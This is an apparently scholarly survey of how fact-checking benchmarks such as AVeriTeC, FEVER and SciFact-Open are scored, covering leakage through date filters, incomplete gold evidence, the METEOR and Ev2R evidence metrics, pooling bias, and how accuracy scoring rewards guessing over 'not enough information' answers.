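All three sets used the same basic procedure, so the differences probably reflect which claims fact-checkers published and who annotated them. None of these shares is a good estimate of how often real claims are undetermined, because fact-checkers presumably publish less often about claims they could not settle, and the blind check removes some borderline cases. The 2025 set also has so few NEI claims that a single one changes recall for the label by more than two percentage points.

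### Pages newer than they look

AVeriTeC's date restriction is approximate. When annotators could not find a claim's date, they used the date of the fact-check, and Google sometimes gives the wrong date for a page. About 6% of the answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to recover the publication dates of the evidence for supported and refuted claims. They found reliable dates for 2,232 of the 5,565 answers, and 419 of these (18.8%) were newer than the claim. When they kept only evidence they could date to before the claim, a model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.2%. They attribute 3.1 points of this drop to the loss of hindsight. The rest is due to missing evidence, since more than half of the claims had none left.

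The 18.8% figure overstates the problem if the question is whether the evidence existed before someone checked the claim. A fact-checker who starts work two days after a claim appears can fairly use a page published one day after the claim. The date filter also applied only to the search bar, so some of the newer pages may be documents that fact-checkers had cited.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, explain how new information gets past a date filter. They used Google's filter to search for pages published before 393 forecasting questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one of about 100 pages contained major information from after the question opened, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. One page was a 2017 missile database that its owners kept updating through 2023. Another was a 2016 article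 whose list of related stories included a report of a missile launch in December 2023. Forecasting questions are close to a worst case, because they ask about events after the cutoff date. Most claims are about something that has supposedly already happened, so later pages are less likely to settle them.

Benchmark designers still rely on these filters. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) introduced QuanTemp++, which uses the same Google filter and also blocks more than 150 fact-checking sites. Lu and Setiawan found that only 4.1% of its evidence was newer than the claim. But they took most of the dates from web addresses and search results, so they would have missed new content added to an old page.

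### A store that contains the answer

The organisers of the 2024 competition gave teams a knowledge store with an average of 955 web documents per claim, to spare them the cost of Google searches. They searched for the claim, the annotators' questions and the annotators' answers. They also searched for altered versions of the claim to add plausible but irrelevant documents, and then added the gold documents.

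Akhtar and colleagues report how often different searches found complete evidence for the same 20 claims.

| Search queries | Claims with complete evidence |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 6 |
| Questions written by a language model | 9 |
| Questions written by annotators | 16 |
| All the queries used to build the store | 19 |

A real fact-checking system has only the claim and the questions it can come up with, so its position resembles the top two rows. A system that uses the store always has the gold documents for each claim, so its task is to pick the right pages from about a thousand, which is still difficult but isn't the same as finding evidence on the web. The sample is small. The model that wrote the questions was weak even for 2023, so current models would probably find evidence for more than nine of the claims.

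The store was less complete than the organisers intended. One team found that the software had failed to extract the text of at least one gold document properly for 297 of the 500 development claims. The benchmark marks an NEI answer wrong even if the page needed to settle the claim is blank.

Because of a date-format error, the store also included pages published after some of the 1,215 new claims, including fact-checks of those claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared each team's score on the new claims with its score on the original 1,000, which the error had not affected. The score is the share of claims with both the right verdict and evidence similar enough to the annotators'. The average was 0.27 on the original claims and 0.30 on the new ones. The organisers did not think the error had much effect on any group of teams, and noted that one team that used Google instead of the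 store also scored higher on the new claims.

The organisers' own figures suggest that the leaked fact-checks may have mattered. The 12 teams that described systems using the store improved by an average of about five points on the new claims, while the three that used Google got slightly worse. Three teams are too few to prove much, but this is the pattern one would expect if the leaked fact-checks helped the systems that had access to them. The organisers have since released a corrected store.

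### Medical answers without guaranteed evidence

*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference in performance between claims with known evidence and claims without it. The system it tests retrieves ten passages for each claim from a collection of 30.3 million medical passages and asks OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for a verdict. The system's F1 for detecting false claims was about 0.7 on SciFact and a related dataset, whose claims come from research abstracts that are mostly in the collection. It was 0.06 on MedExpert, in which clinicians marked errors in chatbots' answers about mental health and pregnancy. Nobody had checked that the collection contained evidence about the statements in MedExpert.

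These two figures are not directly comparable, partly because they use different scoring rules. For the 0.7, only a "refuted" verdict counts as detecting an error, while for the 0.06, NEI counts as well. Under the "refuted" rule, the F1 on MedExpert is 0.08.

A bigger problem is that errors are about ten times rarer in MedExpert. When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections, which lowers precision and therefore F1. The published figures for the "refuted" rule are enough to calculate the size of this effect.

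| | SciFact | MedExpert |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 1,109 claims | 10,174 sentences |
| Errors among them | 237 (21%) | 224 (2%) |
| Share of errors detected (recall) | 81% | 17% |
| False alarms among the other items | 16% | 6% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| F1 if 21% of items were errors | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The verifier raised false alarms less often on MedExpert than on SciFact. If errors had been as common in MedExpert as in SciFact, the verifier's F1 there would have been about 0.24, and the gap would have been roughly threefold instead of eightfold. This comparison is still rough because the units differ. A MedExpert sentence contains nearly three claims on average, and the system flags the whole sentence if it rejects any of them.

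The clinicians' labels are also uncertain. Five clinicians reviewed 225 sentences that the original annotators had marked as factually wrong, and kept only 86 as factual errors. They could see the verdicts and reasoning of six models, which may have influenced them. With the revised labels, recall on these sentences was 26% and F1 was 0.35. F1 rises to 0.51 if verdicts of "not enough information" and conflicting evidence also count as detecting an error. But this subset contains only sentences that a clinician had once doubted, so it is not typical either.

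Recall is the fairest basis for comparison because it does not depend on how rare errors are. The difference between 81% and 26% is still large, but missing evidence may explain only part of it. GPT-5.4 answered NEI for 8% of the claims in the reviewed sentences and "supported" for 78%, so it usually found something that looked like support.

One sentence described dizziness on standing as "also known as orthostatic hypotension". A clinician objected that orthostatic hypotension is a specific diagnosis. The medical collection defines it as a drop in blood pressure, and the verifier correctly answered "refuted" from those passages. When the verifier used Google instead, the results included a hospital's web page that treats the two terms as equivalent, and it answered "supported". An ordinary search could find the deciding evidence, but a different search returned an incorrect page from a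 respectable source.

The scores on other datasets don't closely follow the availability of evidence either. The collection held only 14% of the source documents for CovidFact, a dataset of claims about COVID-19, yet F1 reached 0.78 when every verdict except "supported" counted as detecting an error. However, 68% of the claims are false, so a system that flagged every claim would score 0.81.

Huang and colleagues are right that their system misses most of the errors clinicians find. Their results don't show how many of those misses are due to missing evidence, because the datasets also differ in claims, labels and error rates. Pavlíček and colleagues' comparison is better suited to that question because they checked the same claims with small and large collections.

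### Fact-checks with the verdict removed

Another way to get gold evidence for real misinformation is to use the fact-check itself and hide its conclusion. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, did this for 190 claims in each of four languages. A language model removed every sentence that stated or strongly implied the verdict, and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, judged the claims from what was left. Shah then damaged the articles, for example by deleting the sentences most similar to the claim or changing important details.

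Llama answered "refuted" for 80% of the claims when given the undamaged English articles, 56% after the milder level of targeted deletion, and 17% after the more severe level of misleading edits. With undamaged articles in Greek and Romanian, it answered "refuted" for only 25% and 18%. Translating the claims into English raised these shares to 64% and 51%.

This design can test whether a model understands a long article without being told the conclusion. It can also show how much the language matters, because the translation results compare the same claims in two languages. It even covers claims like the one about sharks, because the article explains what the claimant relied on. But the fact-checker had already found the source, chosen the relevant documents and arranged them into an argument after the claim appeared, so a high score would not show that the model could check a new rumour.

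The results for damaged articles are harder to interpret because Shah counts only "refuted" as correct, even when the evidence has changed. Deleting the sentences that refute a claim may change the correct label y(c, E) to NEI. If an edit changes "the bridge stayed open" to "the bridge stayed closed", a verifier that answers "supported" has read the new text correctly. The fall from 80% to 17% therefore shows that Llama's verdict depends heavily on the article, which is partly a good sign. To find out how often the model misread the damaged articles, people would have to relabel them, as Atanasova and colleagues did with their shortened evidence.

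Shah reports using only refuted claims, but the German score seems to have included other claims too. Llama's 70.53% in German corresponds to 134 of 190 claims, and only 109 of the German claims are labelled "refuted".

### Separating reading from searching

Despite these limits, gold-evidence tests are useful because they separate errors in reading evidence from errors in finding it. If a verifier gives the wrong verdict even with the right passage, better search won't fix that error.

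MedExpert has no gold evidence, so its F1 score does not show whether a system missed an error because it retrieved poor passages or because it misread good ones. Huang and colleagues had another language model inspect the verifiers' reasoning instead. It found no fault in 89% of GPT-5.4's explanations and only 64% of Mistral Small 3's, although the Mistral model had detected more of the errors. The inspecting model agreed only moderately with human reviewers (kappa 0.57), so its judgments are a weak substitute for knowing which passage decides the claim.

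Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested their first system on AVeriTeC twice, once with the annotators' gold questions and answers and once with evidence the system found itself. With its own evidence, the system's F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.69 for "refuted" and from 0.59 to 0.16 for NEI. Nearly all of the decline was in labels other than "refuted", and NEI fell the most.

However, part of the 0.59 may come from the system recognising a phrase that a live search seldom returns. Annotators wrote "No answer could be found" for about 4% of the questions. If most of these belong to NEI claims, the system could have learned to associate the phrase with that label, much as Qiu and colleagues' models learned to recognise placeholders.

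A developer can learn more from gold evidence by testing the system on the same claims in three ways: with the gold passages, with a knowledge store that contains them, and with a live search limited to pages that existed when the claim appeared. A drop in accuracy between the gold passages and the store shows how often the system picks the wrong documents or is misled by the extra ones. A further drop with live search reflects evidence that the system could not find or that was not available. For those claims, the gold label may no longer be correct, so someone has to read what the search returned before counting an NEI answer as a mistake.

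## Scoring retrieved evidence against an incomplete reference

Suppose a benchmark's annotators recorded the city road log as gold evidence that Tolland Bridge closed to all traffic on 12 May. A system searches the web, finds a police notice announcing the closure and answers "supported". Most readers would accept the notice, but a scoring program that checks for the road log will mark the answer wrong.

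Benchmarks should check evidence as well as verdicts, because a system can reach the right verdict by luck or from an irrelevant passage. But they check the evidence against a list made by annotators, who rarely include everything that would settle a claim.

### FEVER's complete-set rule

For supported and refuted claims, FEVER gives credit only if the verdict is right and the system returns at least one complete set of gold sentences. Some claims have several sets. About 17% of claims need more than one sentence as evidence. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA needs one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank, and a system that returns only one of these gets no credit.

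Thorne and colleagues' first system scored 31.87% on the test set under this rule and 50.91% without it. For about 19% of claims, it gave the right verdict without retrieving a complete set of gold evidence. Some of these verdicts must have been right by chance, but others rested on good evidence that the annotators had not recorded.

For 1% of the claims, expert annotators searched all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence. The ordinary annotators had recorded 72.36% of those sentences. Many of the missing ones were redundant. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, mostly film credits, and an annotator who had already found one such sentence had no reason to look for the rest. But a system that returns one of those 34 sentences gets no credit for it.

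When the gold evidence is incomplete, deleting gold sentences to make "not enough information" training examples can leave behind enough evidence to settle the claim. This probably happened with some examples in FEVEROUS. To reduce this risk, *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) uses several language models to find supporting sentences and adds any sentence selected by most of the models to the gold evidence.

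The 72.36% is calculated over sentences, so a few claims like the one about Akshay Kumar can lower it a lot. An analysis of 961 of the system's errors is more informative about claims. In 210 of these errors (21.85%), the system had found evidence that the annotators had missed. In 274, it had the right verdict but not the required evidence. Thorne and colleagues don't report how many errors fall into both groups. Giving the system credit for the 210 cases would raise its score from 32% to about 47% if its verdict was right in all of them, but would not change the score if its verdict was wrong in all of them.

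Still, most of the errors counted under the rule were real failures, since the system had found no correct evidence in 58% of them. Thorne and colleagues accepted that they could not make the gold evidence complete. They recommended using the rule during development and having crowd workers judge the unlisted sentences later for a more reliable result.

A newer experiment shows that a system can still reach the right verdict without retrieving all the gold evidence. When Pavlíček and colleagues moved their system from small stores of passages to the whole of Wikipedia, it recovered the complete gold evidence for 11 fewer of the 66 FEVER claims that have any, but its correct verdicts on those claims fell only from 57 to 56. The model may have found equivalent passages or remembered the answers. FEVER's rule would penalise it in either case, and someone would have to read the passages to tell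 which had happened.

### How the AVeriTeC score works

FEVER can compare sentences by their position in Wikipedia because everyone uses the same copy. On the open web, the same fact appears on many pages in different words, so AVeriTeC compares the text of the system's questions and answers with that of the gold ones. For the claim that the USA has reduced its greenhouse emissions, one gold question is what the country's total emissions were in 2007, and its answer is 7,371 million metric tons.

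In the 2024 competition, Schlichtkrull and colleagues scored each claim in five steps:

1. Keep the first ten question-answer pairs that the system submitted.
2. Compare each of these with each gold pair using METEOR, a measure of word overlap that researchers developed for machine translation.
3. Match submitted pairs with gold pairs, one to one, in the way that gives the highest total. Any gold pair without a partner scores zero.
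4. Divide the total by the number of gold pairs.
5. If the result is below 0.25, the claim scores 0. Otherwise it scores 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

The final AVeriTeC score is the average over all claims. In the invented example below, a claim has three gold pairs, and a system submitted two pairs of its own.

| METEOR | Gold pair 1 | Gold pair 2 | Gold pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
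| System pair A | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| System pair B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The best matching assigns A to gold pair 2 and B to gold pair 1, for a total of 0.65. Dividing by three gives 0.22, so the claim scores 0 even if the verdict is right. If the system submits A twice, one copy can match gold pair 1 and the other gold pair 2, which leaves B for gold pair 3. The total rises to 0.85 and the result to 0.28, so the claim passes although the system has found no new evidence.

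Several teams noticed this during the competition. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested it by adding two copies of each question to their baseline system's output, which raised its evidence score by 2 points and its AVeriTeC score by half a point. Exact copies have little effect, but the scoring favours long submissions in general, because it penalises unmatched gold pairs heavily and irrelevant extra pairs not at all. The top four teams averaged more than nine pairs per claim, compared with 5.6 across all entrants.

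### Word overlap and human ratings

After the 2024 competition, members of 13 teams rated evidence from other teams' systems from 1 to 5 on qualities including coverage, meaning how much of the gold evidence it contained, and relevance to the claim. Over 278 samples, the automatic evidence score had a correlation of 0.005 with coverage and 0.008 with relevance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two always rise together. With a sample of this size, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.12, which would still be very weak.

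Automatic scores and human ratings sometimes disagree sharply. Akhtar and colleagues give several examples in their report on the 2025 competition, though these seem to come from 2024, since they have ratings for five qualities and the 2025 raters judged only two. One claim was that changes to Britain's Highway Code tell drivers to give cyclists five feet of space when overtaking. A system asked two questions about this and answered both with "No answer could be found." Its evidence got a high score, presumably because the questions shared so many words with the gold questions, but the rater gave it the lowest mark for coverage.

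The opposite happened with a claim that foreign journalists in China work in an open and free environment. The gold evidence was that the Communist Party sends the media daily notices about what they may print. The system instead found a survey in which nearly half of foreign correspondents reported interference, harassment or violence. The rater gave this evidence full marks, but the automatic score was low.

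Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos later tried other measures on the same ratings. METEOR without the one-to-one matching had a correlation of 0.229 with coverage, so the matching step was probably a bigger problem than METEOR's reliance on word overlap.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that the human ratings put the teams in roughly the same order as the competition did. This is possible because the ranking also depends on verdicts, and because errors on single claims partly cancel out over a whole test set. A score like this may be enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but developers shouldn't use it to tell which claims their system found good evidence for.

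### Comparing facts instead of words

Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024) proposed a replacement in *Ev2R*. A language model splits the system's evidence and the gold evidence into atomic facts, short statements that each make one point. It then checks whether each fact is supported by the other list, without using outside knowledge. Precision is the share of the system's facts that the gold evidence supports, and recall is the share of the gold facts that the system's evidence supports.

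Their example of the difficulty is alcohol consumption in South Africa. To compare it with other countries, one can find that South Africa ranked ninth out of 53 African countries in 2016, or find that the average South African drinks 7.1 litres and then look up the figures for other countries. To see how this affects the score, suppose the claim is that South Africans drink more alcohol per person than people in any other African country. The facts about the source and the neighbouring country are invented.

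| Fact | In the gold evidence | In the system's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa ranked ninth of 53 African countries | Yes | No |
| The ranking uses United Nations figures | Yes | No |
| The average South African drinks 7.1 litres | Yes | Yes |
| The average person in a neighbouring country drinks 9 litres | No | Yes |

Both sets of evidence refute the claim, but they share only one fact. Precision is 1 out of 2 (0.50), recall is 1 out of 3 (0.33), and F1 is 0.40. Recall also treats every gold fact as equally important, so leaving out the source of the ranking lowers recall as much as leaving out the ranking itself.

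A better language model would not solve this problem, because the current one has read both lists correctly. The gold evidence supports the verdict in one way and the system's evidence supports it in another. Akhtar and colleagues found a similar case among real submissions. The claim was that Nigeria is the fifth-largest recipient of money sent home by people living abroad. The gold evidence ranks Nigeria seventh and the system's evidence ranks it sixth. Either ranking would refute the claim, even though the two don't support each other.

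### Using the verdict as a second check

Ev2R therefore has another component, which uses the gold label but not the gold evidence. A small DeBERTa-based classifier takes the claim and the system's evidence as input and estimates the probability of each verdict. The component's score is the probability of the gold label, and the final score is the average of this number and F1. If the classifier gives "refuted" a probability of 0.90 in the South African example, the final score is (0.40 + 0.90)/2 = 0.65.

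This is only a partial answer because the gold label may be wrong for the evidence the system found. The component also works badly for "not enough information" (NEI) claims. A sentence about penguins does not settle whether a bridge closed, so a good classifier would give NEI a high probability, and the sentence would score highly as evidence.

The table shows how well several scores matched human ratings of the 2024 submissions. The last column covers whether the system's evidence leads to the same verdict as the gold evidence.

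| Score | Coverage | Relevance | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR with one-to-one matching | 0.005 | 0.008 | −0.029 |
| METEOR alone | 0.229 | 0.062 | 0.152 |
| GPT-4o without gold evidence | 0.237 | 0.292 | 0.240 |
| Ev2R's verdict-based component alone | 0.338 | 0.298 | 0.487 |
| Ev2R with GPT-4o | 0.321 | 0.297 | 0.500 |

Ev2R is clearly better than the score it replaced, but its correlations with human ratings are still modest. This is partly because the raters disagreed with each other, by more than a full point on average for coverage, and no score can closely match inconsistent ratings. More surprisingly, the verdict-based component alone does about as well as the complete score. Comparing facts with the gold evidence seems to add little beyond showing where the retrieved and gold evidence differ.

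The advantage doesn't hold everywhere. On pairs of evidence from FEVER, GPT-4o's scores without gold evidence had a correlation of 0.457 with whether the two led to the same verdict, compared with 0.366 for Ev2R. On the AVeriTeC submissions, Ev2R's correlation with verdict agreement fell from 0.500 with GPT-4o to 0.129 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, although Akhtar and colleagues conclude that the choice of language model has only a limited effect. Both models are now obsolete, and a current one would probably compare facts more reliably.

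Ev2R does fix the problem with duplicates. Akhtar and colleagues altered the gold evidence and measured how much each score changed. Repeating sentences lowered Ev2R recall by only 0.1%, compared with 26% for METEOR. Deleting a large part of the evidence, which should lower the score, reduced Ev2R recall by 60% and METEOR by 31%.

### Why 63% and 33% are not comparable

The winner of the 2024 competition had an AVeriTeC score of 63%, and the winner in 2025 had 33.17%. Almost everything about the test had changed between the two years, so the drop does not show that fact-checking systems got much worse.

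The most important change was in the scoring, where the 2025 organisers replaced METEOR with Ev2R's recall and required it to be above 0.5. They left out precision, to avoid penalising useful background, and the verdict-based component, which gives credit for different evidence that leads to the same verdict. The system in the South African example, with a recall of 0.33, would score 0 even with the right verdict.

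Recall still matched human judgment much better than the old score had. Over 198 rated samples from 2025, it had a correlation of 0.404 with the raters' marks for coverage and 0.244 with their marks for relevance. The raters gave 79% of the evidence one of the two highest marks for relevance, but they gave 41% one of the two lowest marks for coverage. Much of the evidence was therefore about the claim but didn't contain what the annotators had found. Some of it probably didn't settle the claim, and some probably settled it in another way.

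The claims and the rules also differed. The 2024 score covers 2,214 claims, some of which came with leaked fact-checks, and the winner used GPT-4o. The 2025 score covers 1,000 newer claims. In 2025, systems had to use models with openly available weights, run on a single graphics card with 23 GB of memory, and average no more than a minute per claim.

*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) reprints the best evidence of how much the scoring matters, a table with both scores for the same systems on the same 1,000 claims. Ullrich and Drchal built AIC CTU, the winning system of 2025.

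| System | Old score (METEOR) | New score (Ev2R recall) |
|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| HUMANE | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Yellow Flash | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| FZIGOT | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| EFC | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Checkmate | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The baseline has the highest score under the old method but ties for the lowest under the new one. Yellow Flash is last by a wide margin under the old method and third under the new one. The two rankings are closer to opposite than to identical, although seven systems are too few to show a general pattern.

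The same team had entered a similar system in 2024 and scored 50%. Its score under the old method fell to 41% in 2025 because of the newer claims, the smaller model and other changes in the test. The new scoring method alone caused the further fall to 33%. These scores don't show what the 2024 winner would have scored under the new method, because the change affected each system so differently. Ullrich and Drchal suggest rescoring the saved predictions from 2024, which would answer the question.

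Both methods are still in use. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) scores AVeriTeC evidence with the old one, so readers need to check which method produced a given "AVeriTeC score".

### Judging what systems find

Another way to deal with an incomplete reference is to have people judge the evidence that systems actually return. Researchers who build tests for search engines call this pooling. Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *SCIFACT-OPEN*, used it to extend SciFact from about 5,000 research abstracts to 500,000. With 279 claims, this gives about 140 million pairs of a claim and an abstract, far too many for people to read. They chose which pairs to judge as follows:

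1. A search engine retrieves 50 abstracts for each claim.
2. Four verification systems each estimate how likely every retrieved abstract is to support or refute its claim.
3. The 250 pairs about which each system is most confident go into the pool. Because the systems sometimes chose the same pairs, the pool contained 732 pairs instead of 1,000.
4. An expert labels each pair in the pool, and another annotator checks the label.

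The experts found evidence in 251 of the 732 pairs. Adding the 209 pairs from the original dataset gives 460 pairs that support or refute a claim. The benchmark treats all the others as NEI. Nearly all of the 140 million pairs are therefore labeled NEI only because nobody checked them for evidence.

Wadden and colleagues checked how much evidence this procedure misses by applying it to the 209 pairs they already knew about. It would have selected 171 of them (82%). If it missed new evidence at the same rate, there would be about 55 more pairs to find. The real number is probably higher, because all four systems were built for the original dataset. The systems also agreed much less about the new abstracts, and 154 of the 251 new pieces of evidence came from one system alone, so a fifth system would probably have found more.

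This puts later systems at a disadvantage, because the benchmark counts any good abstract they find outside the pool as a false positive. To measure the effect, Wadden and colleagues recalculated each system's F1 as if its own predictions had not gone into the pool. They also tested ARSJoint, which became available only after they had finished collecting evidence.

| System | F1 with its own predictions in the pool | F1 without them |
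|---|---|---|
| MultiVerS | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| MultiVerS10 | 51.3 | 43.7 |
| ParagraphJoint | 50.3 | 42.3 |
| VerT5erini | 36.4 | 30.5 |
| ARSJoint | – | 41.4 |

Three of the four systems lose about 15% of their score when their own predictions are left out of the pool. In the first column, MultiVerS10 and ParagraphJoint seem to be about nine or ten points better than ARSJoint, but their lead falls to one or two points without those predictions. The score for MultiVerS hardly changes, which Wadden and colleagues attribute to the system finding little new evidence.

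They recommend comparing new systems with the figures in the second column. This is much fairer, although a system can still benefit from having a similar system in the pool. MultiVerS and MultiVerS10, for example, have the same design and differ only in their training.

The bias is likely to be worse when the pool comes from a single source. *FactIR* (Venktesh V and Setty, 2025) is a test of search methods built from the records of one commercial fact-checking tool. It has 1,413 human judgments for 100 claims and a collection of 90,047 documents, so people judged about 14 documents per claim. Standard search metrics count every unjudged document as irrelevant. One search model, Stella, scored less than a third as high as a standard word-matching formula, even though several AVeriTeC teams had chosen models from the same family because they topped a public leaderboard. Stella may be bad at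 this task, or it may have returned useful documents that nobody judged. Reading its top results for a few claims would show which explanation is right.

*ClimateCheck 2026*, a competition on checking climate claims against research abstracts, combines human judgments with an automatic estimate. Its organisers, Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues (2026), adapted Ev2R to score abstracts that nobody had judged. They compare each one with every gold abstract for the claim, keep the closest match, and average its F1 with the probability that a classifier gives to that gold abstract's label. This allows for several routes to a verdict, provided the annotators recorded at least one abstract for each. The organisers had to leave out 9 of the 172 test claims because all their gold abstracts were labelled NEI, which left no evidence for comparison.

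An automatic estimate takes little work, but it still favors evidence similar to what the annotators found. When a new system searches in a different way, people need to judge the evidence it returns that is missing from the reference. They should then add whatever they accept to the reference and rescore the older systems, since some may have returned the same abstracts and lost credit for them.

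## How accuracy scores reward guessing

Suppose a benchmark labels the claim that Tolland Bridge closed to all traffic on 12 May "refuted". The annotators' gold evidence is a local news report that cars crossed the bridge all day. A system checking the claim finds only the April council minutes, which do not settle it because they give no date for the closure.

| System's verdict | Correct for the evidence it found? | Matches the gold label? |
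|---|---|---|
| Supported | No | No |
| Refuted | No | Yes |
| NEI | Yes | No |

Accuracy depends only on the last column, so the system loses a point if it reads the minutes correctly and answers "not enough information", but gains one if it answers "refuted" without evidence.

The AVeriTeC score also checks the evidence, but this only partly solves the problem. If the minutes fail the evidence check, every verdict scores 0. If they pass, which can happen when the system's questions resemble the annotators', only "refuted" scores 1. NEI therefore never scores higher than "refuted". The 2025 competition changed the evidence check, but according to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), when the evidence for a claim passes, the system still gets credit only if its verdict matches the gold label.

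### A system that could not answer NEI

Papelo, a team in the 2024 competition, responded by removing the NEI label. *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (Malon, 2024) describes the team's system, which generates a question about the claim, searches Google, answers the question from one of the results and then generates the next question. After five questions and answers, GPT-4o assigns the verdict. Malon tested this last step on the first 200 development claims, once with all four AVeriTeC labels and once with only "supported" and "refuted".

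| | Four labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.415 | 0.750 |
| F1 for "supported" | 0.486 | 0.716 |
| F1 for "refuted" | 0.593 | 0.841 |
| F1 for NEI | 0.148 | 0 |
| F1 for conflicting evidence | 0.069 | 0 |
| AVeriTeC score | 0.245 | 0.495 |

The two-label version is always wrong when the gold label is NEI or conflicting evidence, which is about 15% of the development set. It still got 150 claims right, compared with 83 for the four-label version. Macro-F1, which is meant to keep rare labels from being ignored, also rose from 0.32 to 0.39. Malon decided that it is "always best to guess another label". The four-label version would probably have got fewer claims right than a program that always answered "refuted", which is the gold label for 61% of the development set.

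For at least 67 of the supported and refuted claims, GPT-4o gave the right verdict only when it had no other labels to choose from. The evidence may have settled these claims, and GPT-4o may have been too cautious. The prompt may have encouraged caution by asking whether the evidence "fully supported" the claim. Or the evidence may have left the claims open, and GPT-4o got the verdict some other way. Malon points out that the model may use knowledge it already has, and that its training data extend past the dates of the claims, so it could have seen the published fact-checks. A blind guess of "refuted" also has good odds, because refuted claims outnumber supported ones five to two. Someone would have to read the evidence for the 67 claims to find out which explanation is more common.

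### How the other teams did on NEI claims

In Schlichtkrull and colleagues' breakdown by gold label, the average AVeriTeC score was 0.36 on supported claims, 0.32 on refuted claims and 0.06 on NEI claims. Dunamu-ml had the best score on NEI claims, 0.31, while the overall winner scored 0.12. Papelo, which came fifth of 21 teams overall, scored 0 on them, as did five other teams. These scores require adequate evidence as well as the right verdict, so they may understate how often some systems answered NEI. Dunamu-ml also had the best retrieval results, which probably explains part of its lead on NEI claims.

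Claims labeled "not enough information" made up about 9% of the test, so Dunamu-ml's 19-point lead over the winner on those claims added less than two points to its overall score. Trailing the winner by 23 points on refuted claims lowered that score by about 15 points, and Dunamu-ml finished fourth.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that ignoring the rare labels was a common strategy. The main defence they give is that language models choose these labels too often, which was Malon's experience with GPT-4o. Removing NEI would then correct a known bias. The F1 of 0.148 fits this explanation, but it measures agreement with the gold labels, not whether the NEI verdicts were correct for the evidence the system had found.

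The competition's human raters provide a better test, because they read evidence from the submitted systems and chose a verdict for it themselves. The published percentages imply that they judged the evidence insufficient in 68 of 278 samples, or 24%, far more than the share of claims with a gold label of NEI. For those 68 samples, the systems had answered:

- "refuted" for 41
- NEI for 15
- "supported" for 8
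- conflicting evidence for 4

The systems rarely made the opposite mistake. They answered NEI for only five of the 182 samples in which raters judged that the evidence supported or refuted the claim. The figure of 68 is rough, because the raters belonged to competing teams and careful readers often disagree about whether evidence is enough. It may be too low, since the organisers had already removed evidence that raters considered empty, unintelligible or completely irrelevant.

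GPT-4o may well have chosen NEI too often when it had the option, but the systems that teams submitted usually gave a definite verdict when a human reader thought the evidence was insufficient.

### When NEI is the better bet

A system that maximises accuracy should pick whichever gold label is most probable given everything it has seen. In AVeriTeC's development set, 61% of claims are refuted and 7% are NEI, so before any search the odds favour "refuted" by 8.7 to 1. Let x be what the system observes, including its search results. By Bayes' rule, NEI is more probable than "refuted" only if

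P(x | NEI) / P(x | refuted) > 0.61 / 0.07 ≈ 8.7.

The system therefore needs a signal that is about 8.7 times likelier when the gold label is NEI than when it is "refuted".

An inconclusive search may be too weak a sign of an NEI label to make NEI the best-scoring answer. Suppose a system's search is inconclusive for 80% of NEI claims and 20% of refuted and supported ones. Out of 1,000 claims with AVeriTeC's label shares, the search is then inconclusive for 56 NEI claims, 122 refuted claims and 49 supported claims. NEI is the correct verdict on the system's evidence in all 227 cases, but answering NEI every time matches the label in only 56 of them, while answering "refuted" every time matches it in 122.

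If a better search were inconclusive for only 5% of the refuted claims (about 31), NEI would become the better answer. The incentive to guess is therefore strongest for systems with poor search, which have the most reason to abstain.

The threshold also depends on the mix of labels. FEVER's test set has equal numbers of each, so NEI is the best guess whenever the system sees a signal that is more likely under NEI than under either of the other two labels. A balanced test makes NEI the best guess more often, but answering NEI after finding only the council minutes would still count as an error.

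### Charging for wrong answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem across language model benchmarks. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If two models have the same knowledge, the one that guesses when unsure will outscore the one that says "I don't know". Developers train their models to do well on these benchmarks, so the models keep guessing. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a few hallucination tests would change this, and want to change how the main benchmarks are scored.

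One solution is to give 1 point for a right verdict, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong verdict. A verdict with probability q of being right then has an expected score of q − λ(1 − q), which is higher than the score for abstaining only when q is greater than λ/(1 + λ).

| Penalty λ | Answer only if confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 |

With a penalty of 3, a system that is 70% sure of "refuted" has an expected score of 0.70 − 3 × 0.30 = −0.20 if it answers, so it should abstain. The two-label version of Papelo's system got 150 claims right and 50 wrong, for a total of 150 − 3 × 50 = 0, the same as if it had abstained on all 200. To score above zero, it would have had to identify the claims it was most likely to get wrong and abstain on those.

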